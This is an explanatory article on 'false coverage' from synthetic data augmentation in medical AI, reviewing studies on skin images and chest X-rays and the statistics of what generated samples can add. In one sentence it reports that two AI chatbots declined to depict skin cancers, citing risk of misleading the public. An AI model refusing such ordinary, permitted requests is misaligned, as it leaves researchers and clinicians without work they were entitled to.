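# False coverage from synthetic data in medicine and other sensitive domains

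## What generated samples can and cannot add to a training set

Synthetic augmentation adds computer-generated samples to the real data used to train a machine-learning model. Developers use it where real data are scarce, expensive or private. Medical data tend to be all three, because a rare disease brings few patients to any one hospital, specialists have to label scans by hand, and privacy law limits what institutions may share. The generated samples can be images, laboratory values, clinical notes or whole patient histories. Developers of face recognition and financial models use synthetic augmentation too.

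Suppose a hospital assembles a training set for a model that predicts heart failure. A summary table lists 2,000 patients in each of ten groups, men and women in five age bands, but only 20 of the records for women over 80 describe real patients. A computer program fitted to those 20 records produced the other 1,980, so everything the model can learn from the training set about women over 80 comes from 20 people. If those 20 women all attended one clinic, the generated records reflect that clinic's practices too.

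Nominal coverage is the number of real and synthetic samples a training set holds for a group or condition, which is 2,000 for these women. Effective coverage is the amount of real information the set holds about that group or condition, which here is roughly what 20 patients can supply. False coverage is high nominal coverage with low effective coverage. It matters because counting samples by group is the simplest way to check a dataset for gaps, and augmentation raises the count whether or not it fills the gap.

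Effective coverage is harder to measure. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approached it through classifier accuracy, asking how many synthetic images give the same improvement as a given number of additional real ones. On microscope images of blood cells and two collections of everyday photographs, they always needed more synthetic images than real ones, with diminishing returns as they added more. For opinion surveys, *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) offers an "effective synthetic sample size", the amount of information from language-model answers that a researcher can mix into a small real sample while keeping the confidence intervals valid.

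### How generators make samples

A generator is any method of making synthetic samples. The oldest kind, the rule-based simulator, needs no patient records to imitate. Experts write down how often a disease begins, how it progresses and how doctors treat it, and the program uses these rules and random numbers to simulate the histories of imaginary patients.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, works on tables of numbers. It picks a real record from a rare class, finds a similar record of the same class, and creates a new record at a random point on the line between them. For example, it might create a 55-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 130 from a 50-year-old with a pressure of 120 and a 60-year-old with a pressure of 140.

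A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into samples, the second classifies samples as real or generated, and training improves both. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the first network produces a few kinds of sample that the second classifies as real, but omits other kinds found in the real data.

Variational autoencoders compress each real sample into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the sample from that list. They then generate new samples from random lists. The images they generate tend to be blurry. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, found them blurrier than images from three related methods that start from noise.

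Diffusion models belong to that noise-based family. During training, a program adds random noise to real images step by step, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The result is usually high quality, but generating it takes many passes through the network.

Language models learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and they can write the record of a 70-year-old woman with lupus on request. They draw on that text, which may not include any patient of the hospital in question. They can also produce fluent statements with no basis in fact.

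Developers can usually tell a generator which diagnosis, sex, age, race or hospital a sample should show. This is called conditioning. The sample gets the requested label, but its content may not match. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) prompted a diffusion model for chest CT slices by age, sex and COVID-19 status, then ran separate classifiers on the output. The sex classifier agreed with the requested sex about 85% of the time. The age classifier, choosing among five age bands, agreed with the requested band only 33 to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier may account for part of the shortfall, since age is hard to read from a single slice. Even so, a count of 2,000 slices of women over 80 based only on the prompts may overstate how many slices fit that description.

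### Judging the samples and the model

A synthetic sample is clinically plausible if, according to medical knowledge, it could belong to a real patient. A table of synthetic patients can reproduce every average in the original and still contain a man with an ovarian cyst. Venerito, Morrone and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic data in rheumatology*, reviewed 228 studies of synthetic health data and concluded that statistical fidelity is not enough to establish plausibility, and that researchers seldom ask domain experts to check for plausibility. Developers more often rely on automatic quality scores, which compare the real and synthetic datasets, each as a whole.

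A plausible sample may still be useless for training, so the finished model must be evaluated too. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more attributes, such as women over 60. The fairness gap is the difference in performance between the subgroup on which the model performs best and the one on which it performs worst. If a model's highest subgroup AUROC is 0.90, for men under 40, and its lowest is 0.78, for women over 80, the gap is 0.12. External validation means testing the finished model on real data from a site or population not used to develop it.

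### When augmentation succeeds

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, give a formal account of the goal. A developer holds a base dataset of n records drawn from a distribution P, for instance the patients of a university hospital. A generator makes further records from an augmentation source. The developer trains a base model on the real records alone and an augmented model on real and synthetic records together. The model will serve a target distribution Q: the deployment population, meaning the patients on whom someone will use the system, with their equipment and local practice. Augmentation succeeds if

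error of the augmented model on Q < error of the base model on Q.

This condition does not include balance between groups, realism, or error on P. A test at the developer's own hospital measures error on P. That is enough if P and Q are the same population, but if they differ, a gain on P may disappear on Q or become a loss.

What generated samples can add depends largely on what the generator learned from. In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator learns only from the dataset being augmented, which Wang and colleagues call the closed-set case. In external-source augmentation, the generator has also learned from other data or from outside knowledge, such as another hospital's records, a large pretrained image model, or a causal model of the disease.

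Kulynych and colleagues argue that a bootstrapped generator cannot systematically correct a mismatch between P and Q, because it reproduces the patterns of the base data, including the imbalances, and may amplify them. They grant that it can smooth a model's decision boundaries, but cite comparisons in which it did about as well as, or modestly better than, SMOTE or plain duplication of rare records. Clinicians who favour synthetic data accept the same limit. Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026), in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, report several successes with synthetic leukaemia patients, yet write that no generative model can create a group of patients "from thin air" when too few real ones are available for training. Conditioning does not remove this limit, because a developer who requests more records of women over 80 still gets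 records based on the same 20 women.

An external source can lift this limit if it contains something about Q that the base data lack. Kulynych and colleagues explain the gains in Google DeepMind's experiments this way, since the generator had also learned from unlabelled images from the deployment setting. A source is not relevant just because it is large. Wang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3, a general image generator with very large training data, for microscope pictures of basophils and eosinophils, two kinds of white blood cell. The results looked little like the real cells because the model associated almost no visual information with their names.

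Kulynych and colleagues identify a circular dependency in testing whether a source was relevant enough. Checking the condition above requires labelled real data from Q, and a shortage of those data is often the reason for augmenting. In their example, a hospital adds samples from a pretrained generator, sees its internal cross-validation improve, and deploys the model in a different clinical setting with different patients. Without data from that setting, the hospital cannot know beforehand whether the improvement will hold there.

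A developer may have hundreds of real cases from Q, too few to train on but enough to test with, and Kulynych and colleagues regard augmentation as viable in that situation. With only 20 cases, test results are much less precise. If a model detects 16 of 20 sick women, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. Few augmentation schemes have effects large enough to detect with an interval that wide.

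Ibrahim and colleagues propose using synthetic patients in the test set as well. They scored the same classifiers on a small real test set, a synthetic one, and a large real set of 71,037 slices used as ground truth. The subgroups ranked in the same order on the synthetic set as on the large real set, but not on the small real set. Compared with the small real set, the synthetic set also gave better estimates for subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, and worse estimates for larger subgroups. This is encouraging, but the researchers needed the 71,037 real slices to establish it, and most of those slices came from the pool used to train the generator. A hospital without that much real data would have to trust its own synthetic test set without this check.

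### Twenty patients

Suppose that 10% of patients like the 20 women over 80 show a certain sign. The chance that none of the 20 shows it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In that case, a bootstrapped generator has no example of the sign, and the 1,980 further records will ordinarily contain none either. There is a 27% chance that exactly one of the 20 shows it, in which case every synthetic woman with the sign is a variation on a single patient.

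Generated records can make an estimate look more precise than it is. The standard error of a prevalence p estimated from n patients is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.1 and n = 20, it is 0.067, or almost seven percentage points. An analyst who counts generated records and enters n = 2,000 gets 0.0067, so the estimate looks ten times as precise even though nobody has observed another patient. The error is serious when none of the 20 patients happened to have the sign. Zero cases among 20 people are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a prevalence of up to about 14%. Zero among 2,000 would rule out anything above 0.15%, including the true figure of 10%.

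*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves the general result that synthetic records add no information about an unknown quantity θ beyond the real data if their generator was fitted only to those data, however sophisticated its design. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine θ. For a prevalence p, it equals n/(p(1 − p)), about 222 for the 20 patients, and the standard error is one over its square root. Let X be the real sample and S the synthetic records. The joint probability of X and S is the probability of X given θ multiplied by the probability of S given X. The second factor does not contain θ, because the generator used only X and random numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the second term. X and S together therefore contain exactly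 as much information about θ as X alone.

An analyst can partly repair the standard error. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive a correction for estimates computed from m synthetic records when the generator learned from n real ones: multiply the naive standard error by the square root of 1 + m/n. With m = 2,000 and n = 20 the factor is about 10, and 0.0067 goes back to 0.067. (The formula assumes synthetic records only, but 20 real ones among 2,000 hardly change the result.)

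The correction is the minimum needed, because neural generators add errors of their own that the formula does not account for and that shrink too slowly as the sample grows. Decruyenaere and colleagues drew repeated samples of 5,000 people from a census dataset, generated 5,000 synthetic people from each, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the average age. With a conventional statistical generator, the intervals contained the true average 83.5% of the time before correction and 95% after. With a GAN on default settings, they contained it 12% of the time before correction and 13% after.

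These results bear on proposals to complete under-recruited clinical trials with synthetic patients. Eckardt and colleagues report that replacing the control group of a finished leukaemia trial with synthetic patients reproduced the original outcome. Kulynych and colleagues answer that the true treatment effect is unknown in a trial still under way, so nobody can check whether the synthetic patients moved the estimate towards or away from it.

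### What extra samples can contribute

Dale and colleagues explicitly exclude prediction from their argument. Their theorem concerns the information in a dataset, but a classifier trained on a small dataset may use that information badly. Generated samples can help it do better even when they add no new information.

One way generated samples can help with a rare group is by carrying over what it shares with other groups. A generator trained on CT scans of patients of all ages has thousands of examples of ribs, lungs and the marks of infection, most of which look much the same at 55 and at 85. It can combine this common anatomy with the few features specific to the rare group. This works to the extent that the disease looks alike in both groups, and it misleads where older patients present differently. Dale and colleagues similarly describe the legitimate use of augmentation as putting prior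 knowledge into a model. Rotated copies of a photograph are the simplest case, because whoever adds them already knows that orientation should not affect the answer.

Extra samples can also regularise a model, that is, keep it from fitting the accidents of a small training set. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, show that added data can reduce error on the target even when they are unrelated to it. They trace this to Stein's paradox, the classical statistical result that anyone estimating three or more averages at once can lower the total expected error by pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary fixed point. The pull must have the right strength, and Jain and colleagues find it crucial to weight the added data optimally, since simply pooling them with the real data does not guarantee the benefit.

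Too much synthetic data undoes the gain. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real brain MRI scans, then added between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic ones. As they added more synthetic scans, error fell and then rose, while adding real scans kept reducing it. The generator had learned from many other scans by the same contractor, so this was external-source augmentation. In a second experiment, the real training scans came from a different contractor than the test scans, and adding synthetic scans in the style of the test data improved results markedly. Shidani and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of no more than two synthetic samples per real one. Their formula for the best ratio is less dependable, because it gave 1.96 on raw pixel values and 0.12 after a routine rescaling of the same images.

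Bootstrapped augmentation has a more mixed record. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on blood-cell images from 97.83% to 98.56%, a third fewer errors, by adding four synthetic images for each real one. Kua and Song tested four generators and four classifier designs on six datasets and found both gains and losses. They explain the pattern with an upper bound on the classifier's error. Let n be the number of real images, α the number of synthetic images per real one, and d the distance between the real and generated distributions. Augmentation adds a term proportional to 2αd/(1 + α) to the bound and reduces another term that shrinks as 1/√((1 + α)n). Augmentation has the most room to help when there are few real images, but the generator then has the least data to learn from, which can increase d.

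One of the study's six datasets contains 6,306 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, with 72 in the rarest. If one synthetic image is added for each real one, spread evenly over the classes, the rarest class receives about 900 synthetic images derived from those 72. One classifier design gained accuracy from the two better generators, and the other three designs mostly lost accuracy. Across all six datasets, most of the largest gains came from ordinary transformations of real images, such as cropping, flipping and shifting, without a generator.

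*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* suggests a reason for such modest returns. The 2026 study tested very small datasets, including images for medical triage, and found that synthetic images had no consistent advantage over AugMix, a method that applies simple distortions to images. The synthetic images that matched the real data closely and showed the right content tended to be easier to classify than real images. They fell in regions where the classifier already did well, so they did little to refine the boundary between classes. If this holds widely, a filter that keeps only the most convincing samples will raise nominal coverage but leave hard cases as rare as before.

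How a developer uses synthetic samples may matter as much as how many there are. Ibrahim and colleagues made 40,000 synthetic CT slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis, and scored their classifiers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on all 58,499 real slices gave an average of 0.78 across ten subgroups and 0.17 in the worst one. Adding the synthetic slices raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.33. Mixing the synthetic slices with only 500 real ones gave 0.70 and 0.16. When the researchers instead trained on the synthetic slices first and then adjusted the model on 585 real ones, the figures were 0.81 and 0.52. They argue that synthetic slices dominated training in the mixture, where they outnumbered real ones 80 to 1, and that training in sequence gave the real slices the final influence on the model.

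The large gain in the worst subgroup drew on more than the 585 real slices, because the generator had been trained on 62,829 others from 644 patients. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on 500 real slices alone, so it cannot show whether adding synthetic slices did harm or merely failed to make up for the 58,000 missing real ones. According to the paper's description of its data splits, the slices used to train the generator were also used as the test set, which may inflate the scores of every classifier trained on synthetic slices.

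## Skin images: better accuracy from pictures that experts often could not read

Dermatologists diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin than on light skin, and the photograph collections used to train classifiers usually contain far fewer pictures of dark skin. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow such gaps with synthetic images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. Their Google DeepMind study, published in *Nature Medicine*, was the leading positive result of its time. They tested one method on skin photographs, microscope images of lymph nodes and chest X-rays.

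### The method

Ktena and colleagues first train a diffusion model on every image they have, with or without a diagnosis. Each labelled image has a list of numbers encoding its diagnosis and, in some versions, an attribute such as sex, age or skin tone. For an unlabelled image, the list is all zeros. The labelled images come from a single source, but the unlabelled ones may come from anywhere, including places where the classifier will later be used. For skin, one diffusion model generates images of 64 by 64 pixels and another enlarges them to 256 by 256.

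They then request new images, with each value of the attribute equally common and each diagnosis as common as in the real data. If 2% of the real images show melanoma, about 2% of the synthetic ones should too, with half of those melanoma images requested as men and half as women.

Finally they train the classifier on a mixture. Each training example is real with probability α and synthetic otherwise, so the classifier minimises

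α × (average loss on real images) + (1 − α) × (average loss on synthetic images).

They pick α by comparing results on validation data. For skin images, the best value was 0.25, which means three synthetic images for each real one. That ratio is above the two-to-one limit that Shidani and colleagues suggest.

For their method to work, Ktena and colleagues assume that p(x | a, y), the distribution of images x for a given attribute a and diagnosis y, is the same in the training data as in the balanced population they aim for. For example, melanomas in men may be too rare in the training set, but the ones it contains must be representative of men's melanomas in general. Only the proportions then need correcting, and a generator that had learned p(x | a, y) perfectly could correct them. But when a group has few images, the generator must estimate that group's distribution from those few or borrow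 from other groups, which can introduce false coverage.

### Results on skin photographs

Ktena and colleagues had 16,530 labelled teledermatology cases from Hawaii and California, sorted into 27 diagnostic classes. They also had 6,639 clinical images from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions, and 3,900 teledermatology images from Colombia. They used the Australian and Colombian images, without their diagnoses, to train the generator but not the classifier.

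To simulate a severe shortage, the researchers removed images of men from the training set until at most 100 remained, fewer than four per class on average. Their main measure was high-risk sensitivity, the share of melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas that the classifier identifies. With synthetic images, this sensitivity rose by 27.3% on held-out American cases and by 63.5% on the Australian images. The fairness gap between the sexes on the Australian images shrank by a factor of 7.5.

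These are relative gains over a baseline classifier without augmentation. A 63.5% rise could take sensitivity from 20% to 33%, or from 40% to 65%. The paper's summary of results also gives the reduction in the gap as 0.044. If that figure and the relative reduction describe the same comparison, the gap fell from about five percentage points to less than one.

Men, the group short of training images, were over-represented in the Australian test, so better performance on them raised the overall score more than it would have in the American data. The test was also not strictly external validation, because the generator had been trained on unlabelled Australian photographs. These may have included the test images themselves, since the test used all 6,639 images in the Australian collection.

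With up to 1,000 images of men in the training set, results on the Australian images still improved, but Ktena and colleagues also report a minor decline in performance. They suggest that the classifier no longer relied on misleading shortcuts that happened to work on the American cases.

There is less evidence on skin tone than on sex. The Australian and Colombian collections had no skin-tone labels, so Ktena and colleagues could compare skin tones only on American cases. On those cases, synthetic images narrowed the gap between skin tones or left it unchanged.

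### Lymph nodes and chest X-rays

In the lymph-node task, a classifier detects breast cancer metastases in small patches of tissue slides, which hospitals stain in different ways. The generator learned from 302,436 labelled patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones, all from three hospitals, and half of the classifier's training patches were synthetic. The best classifier was also trained with random colour changes to the patches. On patches from a hospital that was in neither model's training data, its accuracy was 48.5% higher in relative terms than that of a classifier trained without augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than that of one trained with random colour changes and no synthetic patches.

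In a preprint of the same title, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) reported a gain of 7.7 percentage points over the baseline. That would be a 48.5% improvement only if the baseline accuracy were 16%, and guessing gives 50% on this task, so the two figures cannot refer to the same baseline result. Either way, the 3.2% is more useful to a developer deciding whether to build a generator, because colour changes take almost no work.

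For chest X-rays, training the classifier on synthetic images alone gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. The generator learned from CheXpert, a public American collection from which the study used 201,055 training images. Ktena and colleagues tested the classifier on 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Averaged over five conditions, AUROC on the NIH images rose by 5.2%. The difference between the sexes fell by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies a drop from about 0.07 to 0.04. AUROC improved by 21.1% for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, benefited only marginally on the NIH images.

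### What dermatologists made of the images

Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists each to rate 488 synthetic skin images. The images were spread evenly over eight classes: the four most common in the data (eczema, psoriasis, acne and seborrhoeic keratosis) and four that the researchers counted as high-risk (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and urticaria). The dermatologists first decided whether an image was good enough to support a diagnosis. They then named up to three diagnoses from a list of more than 20,000 conditions and rated their confidence in each out of 5.

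The three raters found 50.0 ± 12.6% of the images good enough (± standard deviation across raters). Their confidence in their top diagnosis averaged 4.13 ± 0.43. That diagnosis matched the requested condition 56.0 ± 11.9% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses matched it 67.7 ± 12.5% of the time. For comparison, 101 board-certified dermatologists rated 789 real images of the same eight conditions. Their top diagnosis was right 54.0 ± 21.1% of the time, and one of their top three was right 67.1 ± 22.7% of the time.

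The match between 56% and 54% is less meaningful than it seems. Ktena and colleagues interpret it as applying only to synthetic images that experts consider diagnosable, which leaves out the rejected half. On that reading, the dermatologists could both read and correctly name about 28% of all the synthetic images. The study gives no rejection rate for real images, although a real photograph can also miss the body part or view needed for diagnosis. The two groups of images also had different definitions of a correct answer, which was the requested condition for a synthetic image and the pooled opinion of the other dermatologists for a real one.

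A classifier could learn from pictures that a dermatologist cannot read because it adjusts itself slightly for each of many thousands of images, whereas a dermatologist needs enough evidence in one image to reach a diagnosis. A smudge with roughly the colour and border of a melanoma may be enough to improve it slightly. Unreadable images may also act as noise that keeps the classifier from memorising its few real examples. In the skin experiment, they could also have carried over the lighting and framing of the Australian photographs.

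Ktena and colleagues favour a different explanation, that synthetic images are more typical of their condition than real ones. Among more than 15,000 real images, they found only five that clinicians had labelled as melanoma with high confidence, whereas the generator could supply many typical examples. This explanation fits the readable half of the synthetic images better than the unreadable half. The study reports no classifier trained on the readable images alone, so those images could have produced the whole gain.

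The review covered eight of the 27 classes and left out scarcer conditions, such as alopecia areata and hidradenitis, for which developers have the most reason to want synthetic images. Ktena and colleagues also give no ratings by sex or skin tone, so a generator that drew eczema convincingly on light skin but not on dark skin could have received the same score.

### A gain at a hospital the generator had not seen

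Kulynych and colleagues attribute these gains to unlabelled images from the deployment setting, but that explanation fits only the skin experiment. The lymph-node generator had extra unlabelled images, but they came from the training hospitals. The chest X-ray generator learned from CheXpert alone, yet the classifier improved more on the NIH images than on CheXpert's own test images. This was almost bootstrapped augmentation, except that the generator also learned from CheXpert images with an "uncertain" label, which the classifier did not use. Those images contain no information about the NIH's patients or equipment.

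The result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Kulynych and colleagues' argument, that bootstrapped augmentation can never help under such a mismatch. Their more cautious wording, that it cannot help *systematically*, leaves room for a benefit from regularisation, and Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as "another form of regularization".

Regularisation could plausibly help more at a new hospital than at the old one. A classifier trained at one site can lower its training error with cues that work only there, such as the look of a particular scanner. These cues do little harm on test images from the same site but mislead it elsewhere. An inequality that Kua and Song use for a single population makes the point more exact. Write R(f) for the error of a classifier f on the population of interest, and R* for the lowest error that any classifier of the same design could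 reach there. Then

R(base) − R(augmented) ≤ R(base) − R*,

because the augmented classifier cannot do better than the best one. The right-hand side is the room for improvement, and a classifier that relies on local cues has more of it at another hospital than at home. Synthetic images can recover some of that loss without containing any information about the other hospital.

The X-ray experiment fits this account. Ktena and colleagues conditioned the generator only on diagnosis, not on sex, yet the gap between the sexes narrowed. Evening out the number of images of women and men therefore cannot have been the cause.

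Direct evidence of the mechanism is weaker and comes from the skin experiment. Ktena and colleagues measured how far apart the American, Australian and Colombian images were in the classifier's internal representation. Training with synthetic images reduced this distance by 18.6% on average compared with standard image transformations. But RandAugment, which applies random transformations to real images, reduced it further without improving high-risk sensitivity on the Australian images, so smaller distances alone do not explain the gains.

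If regularisation explains the better accuracy, simpler regularisers should achieve much of the same effect. Changing the colours nearly did so for lymph node images, and ordinary transformations matched most of the largest gains in Kua and Song's experiments. But regularisation cannot give a classifier information about a form of disease that is missing from its data.

### Augmentation for dark skin

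In *From Majority to Minority*, Wang, Chung and colleagues tested that limit by varying how many photographs of dark skin a generator learned from. They took images of seven conditions from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection labeled by skin type from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the real training images, then had it redraw each one five times, guided by a prompt that named the condition and a skin type. They tested classifiers on 291 real photographs of dark skin (types V and VI).

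The most accurate of their three classifier designs gave these results:

| Real training images | Accuracy with real images only | Accuracy with synthetic images added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,228 of light skin | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| 1,228 of light skin and 56 of dark skin | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Synthetic images added 3.3 percentage points when the generator was given no photographs of dark skin to learn from, and 9.2 points when it was given 56, eight for each condition. The other two designs also gained more with the 56 photographs. Stable Diffusion had seen dark skin in its general training, which evidently helped, but a few real cases of disease on dark skin made the synthetic images far more useful.

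The researchers also tried Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, using only text prompts. A classifier trained on those images identified the correct condition in 21% of dark-skin test photographs, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven conditions.

In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, Carrión and Norouzi (2026) produced 266,136 synthetic images from 656 photographs of biopsy-confirmed disease that were fairly well balanced by skin tone. Their program erases the lesion from a photograph to obtain healthy skin, then pastes other patients' lesions onto it. For diseases with at least ten photographs, fine-tuned diffusion models also generate new images. Pasting turns 334 real lesions into 80,427 images, about 240 per lesion. Of the 65 disease categories, 25 have only one photograph, so pasting can give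 such a disease hundreds of images that all show the same lesion.

A classifier trained on real images distinguished malignant from benign lesions with 82.4% accuracy on held-out real photographs. Training on synthetic images alone gave 86.4%, and further training on real images raised this to 90.9%. However, training on synthetic images alone lowered accuracy on dark skin from 89.7% to 86.0%, and training on only the healthy and pasted images lowered it to 82.9%. Carrión and Norouzi excluded synthetic images that were based on test photographs, but they do not say whether their diffusion models were trained on test photographs.

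Pasting assumes that a lesion looks much the same on any skin and occurs in the same places. Kulinski, Lim and Rozen (2026), in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, note that skin cancers in people of colour often appear on areas with little sun exposure, such as the palms, soles and nail beds. A cancer copied from a pale, sun-damaged face onto a dark one may look realistic but poorly represent the cancers that dark-skinned patients have. Carrión and Norouzi checked the healthy-skin images for visible faults, and they include review by dermatologists among the improvements still to be made.

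They also tested classifiers on a second collection, an expert-checked part of Fitzpatrick17k. Classifiers trained on their main collection and tested on this one scored 60.5% with real images, 74.4% with synthetic images and 69.8% with both. When they swapped the two collections, accuracy fell from 79.6% with real images to 74.3% with synthetic images and 75.2% with both. On dark skin, accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons and did not change in the other.

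These percentages come from very few images. In the largest loss on dark skin, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 54.5%. Carrión and Norouzi describe a test set with 16 images of dark skin, but every dark-skin percentage they report for this collection is a multiple of one eleventh. If there were 11 images, the classifier went from eight correct answers to six. By the same arithmetic, the 13.9-point gain they highlight is a difference of six photographs out of 43. Neither result is enough to establish whether the method helps at another site.

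*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes a similar approach for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Images from a generator fine-tuned on the dark-skin part of a public archive improved the outlining of lesions in held-out real images. A synthetic lesion can help a model learn to find where a lesion ends even if it would mislead a diagnosis.

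### Skin disease from general image generators

A developer with no medical images to fine-tune on can prompt a general-purpose image generator with the name of a disease. According to Patient Care's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues prompted four generators for images of 20 common conditions in mid-2024. Of the 4,000 images, 10.2% showed dark skin. Two dermatology residents rated a random 200 and judged 15% accurate.

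| Generator | Images showing dark skin | Images rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |

(The unweighted average of the four dark-skin shares is 14%, so the overall figure of 10.2% must be weighted differently.) Firefly was the only generator whose mix of skin tones resembled the US population, but almost none of its images showed the requested disease. A developer who chose a generator by its mix of skin tones would have picked the one with the least medical content.

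More realistic images are not necessarily easier to diagnose. In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025) showed six doctors ten images from DALL-E 2, ten from its successor DALL-E 3 and ten clinical photographs. The doctors recognised every DALL-E 3 image as artificial but only 42% of those from DALL-E 2. Yet they correctly diagnosed the cartoonish DALL-E 3 images 57% of the time and the more photographic DALL-E 2 images 25% of the time. The rate for both generators together was 41%, compared with 72% for the clinical photographs. Only two of the 20 generated images appeared to show skin of colour.

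Newer generators do better at depicting disease. *Diagnostic Concordance and Morphological Realism of Synthetic Dermatological Images*, a 2026 conference poster by Shapiro, Valdman and colleagues, reports on 90 images from Google's Nano Banana 2. Three dermatologists' first diagnosis matched the prompt 63.0% of the time. The poster's headline figure of 83.3% also counts second and third guesses and diagnoses of similar-looking diseases. When the dermatologists missed the condition altogether, the researchers showed them a real photograph of it, and in 84.4% of those cases they then gave a matching or related diagnosis. This suggests that they usually missed the condition because of flaws in the generated image, not because the disease was hard to recognize.

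Three AI models rated the same images more favorably than dermatologists did. The models' first diagnosis matched the prompt 74.1% of the time. They classed 91.9% of the images as real, while the dermatologists rated about 56% as realistic or highly realistic. A developer who used such models to screen synthetic images would let through pictures that dermatologists question. The poster gives no figures for skin tone.

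Generated skin images have become more accurate, but by default they still don't show a wider range of skin tones. In August 2026, Kulinski and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot to depict three skin cancers. Claude and Copilot declined, citing the risk of misleading the public or encouraging self-diagnosis. Every image from ChatGPT and Gemini showed white skin. Plastic surgeons rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's images between 3 and 5 out of 5 and gave all of Gemini's a 2. The sample is small, and any single picture of a white patient is reasonable because most people with skin cancer are white, but a training set built from such defaults would contain no one else. Beyond dermatology, *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* found that white people were overrepresented in 9,060 generated images of patients with 29 diseases.

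Specialised generators can score well on realism and still have the same weakness. In *Objective assessment and virtual lesion simulation of psoriasis lesion severity*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN on 1,250 photographs of psoriasis and conditioned it on redness, scaling and thickness. Viewers told its images from real ones 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. Only 75 of the source photographs (6%) showed type V or VI skin, so a generator could pass this test even if only its images of light skin were realistic.

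### Limits of the Fitzpatrick scale

Nearly all of these counts depend on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin burns and tans in the sun. Ktena and colleagues note the criticism that the scale is less accurate for darker shades, which could lead models to misrepresent people with dark skin. Generators conditioned on these labels have the same problem, because their type VI images reproduce whatever annotators labeled type VI. The comparison of Firefly's images with the US population has another weakness, because the census records race, not skin type.

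Raters also disagree about skin types. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI model and a dermatologist assigned the same type to 45.7% of 129 figures from medical papers, and were within one type for 90.7%. Even with the six types merged into light, medium and dark, they agreed on only 67.4%. The model classed six figures (4.7%) as dark, and the dermatologist classed four (3.1%).

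## Chest X-rays: a training set balanced by sex and race

Public collections of chest X-rays contain hundreds of thousands of images, many labeled with the patient's sex, age and recorded race, so they allow larger tests of demographic balancing than skin photographs do. Researchers at Stanford University built RoentGen, a diffusion model that makes chest X-rays from written descriptions. One of them, Curtis Langlotz, said in a Stanford Medicine feature (2025) that RoentGen could reduce bias by supplying synthetic data for subgroups with too little training data.

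Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, using RoentGen-v2, a second version of the model. They made 565,154 synthetic X-rays of men and women in four racial and ethnic groups, trained disease classifiers with these images, and tested the classifiers on X-rays of real patients from five institutions.

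### Eight patients from one report

RoentGen-v2 is the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, further trained on 66,760 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Each X-ray came with a prompt giving the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the "impression", the radiologist's short summary of the findings. A prompt might read "64 year old White male. Small left pleural effusion."

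To build the synthetic dataset, the researchers turned each report into eight prompts, one for every combination of two sexes and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They drew a new age for each prompt from within five years of the original patient's. The White man's effusion might reappear in an Asian woman of 61 and a Hispanic man of 67. All groups have the same findings in the same proportions, so race no longer predicts disease in the prompts. This also removes any real difference in how often the groups have a disease, and it can produce implausible prompts, such as one for a man based on a report that mentions breast implants.

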